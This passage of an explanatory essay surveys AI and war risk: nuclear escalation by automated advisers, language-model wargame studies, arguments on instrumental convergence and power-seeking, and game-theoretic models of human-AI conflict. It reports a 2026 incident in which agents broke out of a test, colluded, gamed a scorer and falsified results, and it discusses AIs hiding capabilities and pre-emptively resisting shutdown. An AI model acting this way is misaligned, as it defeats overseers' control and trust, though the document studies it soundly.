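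Inspectors would also need to see enough to catch cheating without learning military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite research that finds arms control easiest when a technology's military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and neither the armed forces nor the economy depends on it yet. They believe a project to build superintelligence would meet both conditions, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would be using the result. That looked more plausible in 2024 than it does now that the most advanced models are commercial products and companies use each one to help build the next. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would make cheating even harder to detect.

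### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first formal talks on AI and announced no agreement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no means of enforcement and no limits on AI research.

In September 2026, the White House took steps to establish a hotline for AI incidents. Either side could use it to report accidents or to warn that it had found sabotage in its laboratories. But the hotline would not let either side check how close the other was to superintelligence, and both a moratorium and MAIM would require such checks.

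## Escalation by automated advisers and weapons

A hotline helps only if leaders have time to use it. Automation could help start a war that nobody chose, whereas a preventive attack is deliberate. Suppose that during a crisis a sensor mistakes a rocket test for a missile launch. An AI adviser tells the president that the country could lose its nuclear forces if it waits, and the president, with only minutes to decide, puts those forces on alert. The rival's systems detect the alert and give their own leaders the same advice.

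Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make such a crisis more dangerous, because the race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions.

### False alarms and trust in machines

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning on. If he had, Soviet leaders might have ordered immediate retaliation, according to Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) in *Out of the Loop*.

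Another officer might have believed the computer. People often trust machines too much and check their conclusions too little, a tendency known as automation bias. A system that is nearly always right probably makes this bias worse, because its operators get little practice at questioning it.

Machines may also act too fast for anyone to correct them, as Wiener feared. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but an automated system that launched a nuclear weapon at a city would do permanent damage.

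Leaders' fears can also bias the programs that advise them. The Soviet computer program VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike, but officials gave it mostly information that fitted their belief in American aggression. Its results contributed to a scare later in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

Hacking is a further danger. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games in which some groups of officers, officials and academics had the ability to hack into their opponent's nuclear command system. Many used it, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack.

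### The dead hand

The Soviet Union partly automated its nuclear retaliation during the Cold War with a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked its communications link to Soviet leaders. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and gave a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker authority to launch.

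A person still made the final decision, though with very little information. The system was meant to make retaliation likely even if an enemy killed the leadership, so that no enemy would try. It may also have made Soviet leaders less hasty, since they did not have to launch on a doubtful warning to be sure of striking back.

Some strategists want the United States to have something similar. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a 2019 article by Lowther and McGiffin, who argued that hypersonic missiles and other new weapons leave so little time to respond that America might need an automated system based on AI. Rendall and colleagues think automation could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

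A state could also automate its weapons to frighten a rival into giving way. A threat of nuclear war against a nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, and a leader might do much the same by giving a computer the decision to launch.

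Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in two experiments with about 1,860 members of the British public in total, and in a third with 117 members of Parliament. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use strike aircraft or missiles against its troops. The warning was either vague or an explicit threat to use at least one nuclear weapon. In some versions of the explicit threat, an AI system would launch the weapon automatically.

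In the first experiment, 35% of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored a vague warning, compared with 56% if NATO ignored an explicit threat. All three experiments gave some evidence that automation made the threat more credible or more effective, but the results were inconsistent. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real leader would struggle to prove that the system was on or that it had no hidden off switch.

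### Promises to keep humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements.

- The United States said in May 2026 that it would "in all cases" keep a human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.
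- Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment in 2022.
- Russia said in 2026 that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces.
- China said in 2025 that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and keep weapons under their control, a year after its joint statement with the United States.
- India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control.
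- Pakistan supports the principle and has urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse it.

A human is "in the loop" if a weapon needs a person's authorisation to attack, and "on the loop" if the person can only step in to stop it. But the nuclear states have not agreed on definitions, and as of July 2026 the major ones were not discussing how to enforce the principle. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, also finds that the lack of shared definitions is holding back progress. China said in September that it and the United States had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Gulf News' *US-China rivalry turns AI governance into the new battleground for global power*.

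The pledges cover who gives the order more fully than who advises on it. Even the Dead Hand might have met some of them, since an official in a bunker still had to launch the missiles. The American, British and French wording does cover informing the decision, but a government could claim to comply even if its leader started a war on an AI's advice, as long as an official had passed that advice on.

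### The first tests of AI advice

Researchers have had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders to test whether AI advice tends to favour force. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) created eight imaginary countries and had the same model run all of them for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade negotiations to nuclear attack.

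Most of the five models that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated, even in a scenario that began without any conflict. The models tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Their escalation was often sudden and hard to predict. The researchers also worried that officials who received advice from such models might come to follow it with little thought.

The study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared people with AI models. In its game, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played through a crisis between American warships and Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. In the second round, an American AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Three OpenAI models played the same game separately, each simulating whole teams of advisers.

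Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5, the oldest model, matched the experts on 16, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Where they differed, the models were sometimes more aggressive. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, for example, were more likely than the experts to let the AI weapon pick targets. But all three models were also more likely to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon, so they were not consistently more aggressive.

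The simulated discussions were poor, with little disagreement among the imaginary advisers. Making all of them pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" had no significant effect. A human team is valuable partly because someone may object, and these models did not reproduce that.

### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), published in February, reports a much longer test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

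Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced its own next move and separately chose the one it would actually make, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

Payne also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, even a warning, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would replace it with an action one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was unintended.

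Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on or near the battlefield, were used in 95% of the games, and that 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The 95% figure may be slightly too high, because it seems to include every choice that the scale ranks above a limited strike, and two of those are only threats.

All-out nuclear war was rare. Models reached it three times, and Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and an accident escalated it to all-out nuclear war. In one of them, GPT-5.2 had just described its planned strikes as "strictly limited to military targets".

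In every game, the models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, but none ever did, even when losing badly. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but the mildest option they chose was returning to their starting positions, in 6.9% of choices. After one side took a nuclear action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Deadlines changed the models' behaviour, especially GPT-5.2's. Nine games could run for 40 turns, while the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

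| Model | Games in which it reached nuclear use | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0% | 75% |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in only 17% of its games, and its opponents began to exploit its restraint. With a deadline, it used them in every game, often when its opponents had predicted restraint. Testing it only without deadlines would therefore have made it look much safer than it was. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not completely separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

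The rules of the game probably explain some of the violence. In each turn the side that escalated further gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright. Threats to destroy cities counted for less until someone had used a nuclear weapon. The models' inputs included changes in territory but not the numbers behind the options. Their briefings also discouraged compromise. According to one, backing down would drive away allies, and according to another, the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation".

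Civilian deaths did not affect who won, so a side could win on points despite ruinous losses, as Wiener had warned. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also questions the accident rule. Accidents in the game could only make an action more extreme, whereas a real malfunction might also stop a missile from launching.

But the rules can't fully explain the escalation, because when GPT-5.2 played against itself under the same rules, neither side went beyond nuclear warnings in 40 turns. Real leaders also face deadlines and worry about their allies, so a model that escalates under these pressures is concerning even if the game exaggerates them.

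### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) used a simpler test on a far larger scale. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording, then gave each version to eight American and Chinese models five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

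In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often, in 8% of its answers, and Zhipu's GLM most often, in 23%. Nearly all of the nuclear recommendations were for threats. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, if at all, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

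The answers were the same in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would see one recommendation, perhaps well argued, and would not know that another run might contradict it. Greater consistency did not always mean more restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often.

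The country being advised affected the models' choices more than the wording of the prompt did. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of this may reflect real differences in strategy, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate for three of them, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. Mentioning a tactical strike instead had a significant effect only on DeepSeek.

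### What the tests can show

Both 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but recommended using them in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the difference arises because Payne's figure counts games and the other counts answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include at least one (1 − 0.98^31). The rest of the difference presumably comes from the scoring, the deadlines and the way the players provoked each other.

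A low rate in single answers can therefore be misleading if a government consults its AI many times during a crisis. Neither study measured how human leaders would respond to the advice. They might reject it, ask for other options or call the rival. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with the models', and Payne had no human players. People are not always restrained either, at least when no lives are at stake, since some groups launched nuclear attacks in the hacking war games.

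In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that such games provide data about language models but little about how humans would behave in a nuclear crisis. They suspect that models escalate because of the texts they were trained on. Famous books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Far less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different texts and having it play the same games.

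The results also apply only to the versions tested. None of these studies included OpenAI's GPT-6 models, which might be more careful or just better at winning. Armed forces would probably use models with their own instructions and secret data, which could also change the advice. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), no current method can verify that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. A government therefore can't rule out such decisions by its own model, let alone a rival's.

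The tests support a warning against relying on one answer from one model much more strongly than they support a forecast of nuclear war.

### How AI could help to keep the peace

AI might also prevent some wars. Rendall and colleagues note that it could be less prone than people to the emotions and errors of judgement that make leaders misread one another. The evidence from Payne's games is mixed. The models often predicted their opponents' moves well, but they made some of their worst mistakes just before a deadline. In one game, Gemini's output raised the possibility that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real attack, but still predicted only another threat. GPT-5.2's final move ended in all-out nuclear war.

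Using AI to improve early warning is a more practical hope. AI can process far more sensor data than people can, so it might catch false alarms and give leaders more time. But real attacks are so rare that most alarms would be false even with a very good system. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack on any day is one in ten million and the chance of a false alarm is one in ten thousand. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, there would be far fewer dangerous moments, but about 99% of the remaining alarms would still be false, so officers would need to be as sceptical as Petrov.

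AI could also make nuclear weapons safer without playing any part in the decision to launch. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes uses in planning, in predicting when equipment needs repair and in strengthening human oversight. Schwartz and Horowitz add that AI could search a country's own command system for weaknesses, or search satellite images for nuclear factories and missiles that a rival had promised not to build.

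Limits on AI itself would be harder to verify, so *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* recommends that states also adopt limits unilaterally. A government has good reason to keep AI out of its launch system whatever its rivals do, because an accidental launch would invite retaliation against its own cities.

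## Why machines might come to oppose humans

In 1970 Good imagined a machine outwitting the people who might switch it off, but he did not explain why it would do so. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that a machine with almost any goal will usually achieve more if it keeps running, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it an instinct to survive. He called such tendencies drives and expected advanced AI to have them unless designers deliberately counteracted them. He also described drives to self-improve and to acquire resources.

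Bostrom developed the claim of instrumental convergence, which holds that the same means are useful for achieving most goals. If the claim is true, a superintelligence could come to oppose humans without malice, consciousness, or any goal concerning humans.

### From a goal to a conflict

The argument starts with an AI that has goals, meaning only that it plans and chooses actions likely to bring about some result, as a chess program chooses moves likely to win. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) focuses on systems that also outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that understand what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith expects companies to build them because they would be so useful. A company could instead combine narrower programs, with one proposing business plans, another predicting profits and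 a third checking that the plans are legal. But Carlsmith points out that the combination might still plan and pursue goals, even if none of its parts did.

The next premise is that training does not fix an AI's goals precisely. Developers reward behaviour that seems to match what they want, but it may not. In one example, researchers rewarded a program for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. An AI can also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. Another program learned to open chests with keys, but it also learned to pursue the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

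Another reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that the same means are useful for many different goals. Bostrom's examples are survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and gaining resources. Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has. As an invented example, suppose shutting down leads to one outcome and staying on leaves ten others within reach. If each of the eleven is equally likely to be the one that best serves the AI's goal, staying on is better in ten cases out of eleven.

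OpenAI saw a simple version of this when it had two teams of AI players play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. It rewarded them only for hiding or finding, yet both teams learned to seize the blocks and ramps. The hiders had little direct use for the ramps, but they locked them away so the seekers could not use them to get in.

Humans control most of the world's resources, can switch machines off, and would object to many plans a misaligned AI might make. Such an AI, if capable enough, would therefore have a reason to take away their ability to interfere, with or without violence. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up.

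Many kinds of misalignment would not lead an AI to oppose humans. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and, during certain storms, supplies only one of the two towns it should serve. This could do serious harm, but it would not threaten humanity unless the AI also tried to gain more computing power or resist the engineers who came to correct it.

### Whether a useful thing will be pursued

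Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power helps with many goals but denies that an AI would therefore pursue it until humanity was powerless. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Similarly, an AI that cared slightly too much about whether people drank green tea would be misaligned, but it would not necessarily be willing to disempower them. The argument that an AI would disempower humanity therefore works only if the AI's goals are badly wrong.

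Thorstad doubts that training will produce errors that large in advanced AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to the 2024 model GPT-4o, which rejected it because it would cause unnecessary harm. The programs that wore buckets and hoarded keys were much simpler and had no understanding of harm.

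This answers Russell's example well, since modern AI clearly interprets instructions less literally than that. It is weaker evidence about behaviour, because a model that answers a question correctly may still act differently during a long task.

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would seek power, usually by asking what an agent with randomly chosen goals would do, as in the example with eleven outcomes. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim but shows that it often predicts little. An agent choosing between a factory and a newspaper would gain some power either way, and nobody can predict its choice without knowing its goal. The prediction is more reliable when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because that would help with almost any goal.

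If Tarsney is right, good behaviour by weak systems is only limited reassurance that strong ones will behave well. Carlsmith makes a similar point about people. Most people who would never devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company would still pick up a billion-dollar cheque if they only had to cross the street to get it.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid assumptions about random goals by treating the human ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal is. But it accepts that unless the size of this disadvantage is known, the argument gives "an incentive, not a prediction". That description seems right for instrumental convergence in general. Experiments are needed to find out how strong the incentive is and whether training can outweigh it.

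### Whether intelligence brings a drive for power

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance, which humans evolved because it benefited their ancestors. AI has no such ancestry, so in their view it would have no urge to dominate anyone unless people built one in. The psychologist Steven Pinker also cited women as an example of a highly advanced form of intelligence that evolved without becoming ruthless conquerors.

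Carlsmith replies that the argument for instrumental convergence does not assume that AI resembles humans. A machine with no urge to dominate could still seek control of a laboratory because its plan required one.

Carlsmith takes another version of the objection more seriously. Animals evolved without anyone trying to make them peaceful, whereas developers are trying to make machines obedient and may find it fairly easy. An AI with a faulty goal might never consider plans that involved gaining power. Carlsmith thinks this would be "a delicate dance", because the AI would have to understand the world well enough to see that power would help, and still consistently leave it out of its plans. Training will discourage the power-seeking that developers can see, but it could also teach an AI to seek power only where they can't see it.

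### Whether a superintelligence would discover morality

Some philosophers expect a superintelligence to be good because it would be better than humans at everything, including moral reasoning. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that if humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligence could too, and it would see that filling the universe with paperclips is not worthwhile. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other, which would make it hard to remove the first without damaging the second. There is also some historical support in Aaronson's observation, cited in Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis.

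Dung replies that understanding morality is different from caring about it. A superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics even if its only goal were to make paperclips. It could reconsider that goal but would have no reason to, because changing it would lead to fewer paperclips. People sometimes revise their deepest goals, but Dung thinks AI may differ because training sets its goals separately from its ability to reason. In reinforcement learning, developers choose what to reward, and the system can become extremely good at something pointless that earns rewards, such as moving in circles in a video game.

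The mathematician Olle Häggström described another way a superintelligence could come to be moral. It would be motivated to act morally if objective moral truths exist, if it knew them, and if nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without having some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality, 65% leaned towards objective moral truths and 41% towards the link between moral judgement and motivation.

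Dung answers that the link concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, philosophers who accept the link would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but the link would not have prevented the deaths.

This reply refutes the claim that a superintelligence must be moral, but it is less effective against Railton's weaker claim that moral abilities are likely to develop along with the others. Dung admits that nobody knows whether developers could use any reward whatsoever to train an AI to handle a wide range of complex tasks. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a middle position, in which a superintelligence that revised its goals might settle on one of several stable sets, depending on its initial goals. Developers would then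 need to give it initial goals close enough to a good set.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that humanity will face a single powerful agent. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argue that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, and remain a tool that people and institutions control. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, explains that they separate invention, innovation and diffusion. Building a new language model is invention, using it to make a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt that tool is diffusion. Diffusion has hardly begun.

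On this view, a gap between what AI could do and what people let it do would last for decades. Companies would discover faults in small trials, insurers and regulators would respond, and no AI would control much before people had learned how it fails. Societies made many earlier technologies safer this way. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes, among other things, the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly once it existed.

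Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about hospitals, courts and other cautious institutions. But their argument is weakest for the companies that build AI, which adopt their own new models before anyone else and give them access to valuable computers. An AI that could break into other organisations' systems would not need to wait for those organisations to adopt it.

### The evidence before and after 2023

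Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, but no public example of a misaligned AI seeking power. At that time, sceptics could fairly say that the argument's most alarming step rested on theory.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that by 2026 METR had documented dozens of cases, across all the major AI companies, in which agents clearly violated the intentions of their developers or users. The best-studied case is from July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards.

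OpenAI let three investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research work on its premises for six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. They looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and they feared a check for cheating that OpenAI was not running.

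The investigators looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer or its code, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in obtaining shared computers or login details that might be useful more generally. The figures are approximate because an AI model sorted the agents' reasons for joining, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely.

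Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it would be manipulative. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

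This makes Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o less reassuring. Like GPT-4o, the agents could tell right from wrong when the question came up, but most of them continued what they were doing, much as Dung's distinction between moral understanding and moral motivation would suggest.

Self-preservation is harder to find in the record. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of a good score, so that the others could learn from the result. This may not contradict Omohundro, because several of the volunteers believed they had already lost that chance and so had little left to protect. Agents with similar goals may also have less need for any one of them to survive.

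Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, rejects the idea that the machines went rogue. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering and argues that talk of autonomy helps the company avoid responsibility and makes its products look powerful. She is right that better isolation could have prevented the break-in, but poor isolation doesn't explain why hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face when nobody had asked them to.

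### How far a test score is from power

The incident is strong evidence that training can leave an AI with goals its developers did not intend. It is also a small example of instrumental convergence, because agents with different tasks sought the same computers and login details. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Hugging Face Incident* suggests that training may teach a model to pursue several things, including success at the current task and capabilities that make success more likely in general.

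Still, a test score is a very limited goal. An agent that is sure it will pass has little use for more power, and its goal ends with the test. The agents also directed most of their deception at the automatic scorer. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that METR examined contained falsified results, but the cases investigators noticed were small trials, and they found only rare and weak signs that agents tried to deceive humans. When Hugging Face cut off access, the agents that METR quotes waited or told other agents. But some of them thought the loss was a technical fault, so this does not show how they would have responded to people openly trying to stop them.

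METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training produced the behaviour. Its report does not show an AI seeking lasting control over people, which Thorstad asks defenders of the argument to demonstrate.

The gap between the two kinds of goal depends partly on what developers ask for. An agent with a few days to pass a test needs other people's computers for a few days. If a company told an agent to increase the company's profits for the next ten years, the agent would have a use for money, computers and influence that whole time, and people who wanted to change its instructions would be in its way throughout.

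## Whether humans and machines would fight, trade or neither

If capable AI systems end up with goals that people want to stop them from pursuing, the two sides could still avoid war. Employers and trade unions have conflicting goals too, and they usually reach a deal because a long strike hurts both. Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, uses the bargaining model of war to ask whether humans and machines could do the same. He argues that the usual obstacles to a settlement would be larger between humans and machines than between two states.

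Goldstein limits his argument to AI of roughly human power. Much weaker machines pose little threat, and the model doesn't work for much stronger ones. People don't negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill, because the ants can't do them enough harm. If AI improves quickly, it may spend only a short time in the range his argument covers.

### Three obstacles to a settlement

Goldstein's first obstacle is that the two sides may disagree about who would win. There may then be no deal that both prefer to war. He thinks such disagreement is likely because AI test scores can't be converted into odds of winning, and humans and machines have never fought a war. Some weapons would also work against only one side, such as a virus that kills people but can't infect a data centre. Uncertainty alone need not cause a war, because both sides might still agree on the odds. But machines may analyse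 the evidence differently from people, and people who regard AI as a mere tool may assume they would win.

An AI may also have reason to look weaker than it is. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models people who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If such AIs are fairly rare and can hide their ability easily enough, all of them do so, including those that share human goals. People would then learn little from testing AIs, and catching one in deception would not prove it was hostile.

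The second obstacle is shifting power. AI gets better with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and it may come to improve itself. People therefore can't count on an AI to keep today's terms once it is stronger. Deals on the most obvious subjects would shift power further, since accepting an off switch would weaken the AI in every later dispute, and letting it improve itself would weaken people. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, but that seems too pessimistic. He cites Fearon's argument that rivals may still be able to avoid war by bargaining if power shifts gradually, so people might allow improvements in small steps and inspect each one.

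Goldstein's third obstacle is a lack of focal points, which are solutions people choose because they expect others to choose them. If several people must name the same positive number without talking, they tend to say 1. Schelling argued that shorelines, borders and the distinction between soldiers and civilians help limit wars in this way. Many of these limits depend on symmetry, since each side spares the other's civilians partly to protect its own. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

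In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that holds back alone gets 0, while its opponent gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore worthwhile only if a side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. States can get that confidence from a border or a long-standing custom.

This third obstacle better explains why a war might become total than why one would start. It might even make war less likely, because a war that neither side can limit would be more destructive, so there would be more settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

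### How machines could act together

A war also needs two sides that can organise, and AI systems have no government. Goldstein describes how they might build one. They could begin by striking against the companies that use them, then pool money for research and vote online on decisions. Later they could set up a police force to protect themselves from hostile people and rogue AIs, and collect taxes to pay for it. Very large corporations run by AIs might gain similar power.

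But he thinks they could fight without a government. Most wars today are civil wars, and loosely coordinated AIs might disrupt a state as guerrillas do, especially if its institutions were already weak. The break-in at Hugging Face gives this some support, since hundreds of supposedly isolated agents took part. But those agents had similar tasks and worked together only briefly, and holding an alliance together through a long war would be much harder.

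Goldstein proposes four remedies:

- Measure AI's military abilities better, including through war games.
- Cap the growth of AI's abilities, and restrict the use of AI to improve AI.
- Make AI systems more like people, so that the two sides have comparable things to lose. Some AIs could be clearly civilian, and AIs might even have a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. Governments could also publish "price lists" that match each human city with a computing cluster, an idea adapted from the physicist Leo Szilard.
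- Give AIs a place in democratic institutions, because democracies rarely fight one another.

The first two would be useful even if the rest of the theory were wrong. The third conflicts with another of Goldstein's suggestions, making AIs identify with existing countries so that they don't form a separate side. The fourth has a practical problem: software can copy itself, so one AI with a billion copies could outvote any country.

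### A game in which both sides attack

People might provoke the conflict themselves. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Omohundro and others concentrated on AI that causes a disaster by pursuing its objective in an unexpected way. In Totschnig's view, they neglected the possibility that an AI would see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. The criticism is a little harsh, since Omohundro had explained why machines would resist shutdown. But the distinction is useful, because whether an AI sees people as a threat depends partly on what people do.

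*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) traces much of the danger to the law, which treats an AI system as its owner's property. A company that finds its AI somewhat misaligned has good reason to retrain or delete it, and the police and courts would side with the company. An AI that foresees this has reason to act first, against the government as well as the company.

They turn the situation into a game with invented payoffs. For humans, "attacking" includes switching the AI off or changing its goals.

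| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever humans do, and better for humans whatever the AI does. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to lose everything.

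Only the order of the numbers matters, and it reflects the assumptions that striking benefits the attacker and that the victim can't retaliate enough to change this. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, including some in which peace is stable once each side trusts the other. They chose this one partly because conflict is hardest to escape in it. Their conclusion that conflict is the default therefore depends as much on the choice of game as on any evidence about AI.

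A right not to be deleted could prevent a fight, but the arrangement is fragile. In one version of the game, this right lets humans keep exploiting an AI but guarantees it 1,500 if it obeys. The AI then obeys, since fighting would bring it only 1,000, and humans keep 3,500. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, however, humans would have only 3,999 to share with an obedient AI. Giving it the 1,000 it could get by fighting would leave them with 2,999, less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. An AI might also doubt that people would keep respecting a right that costs them money.

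### Trade as a way out

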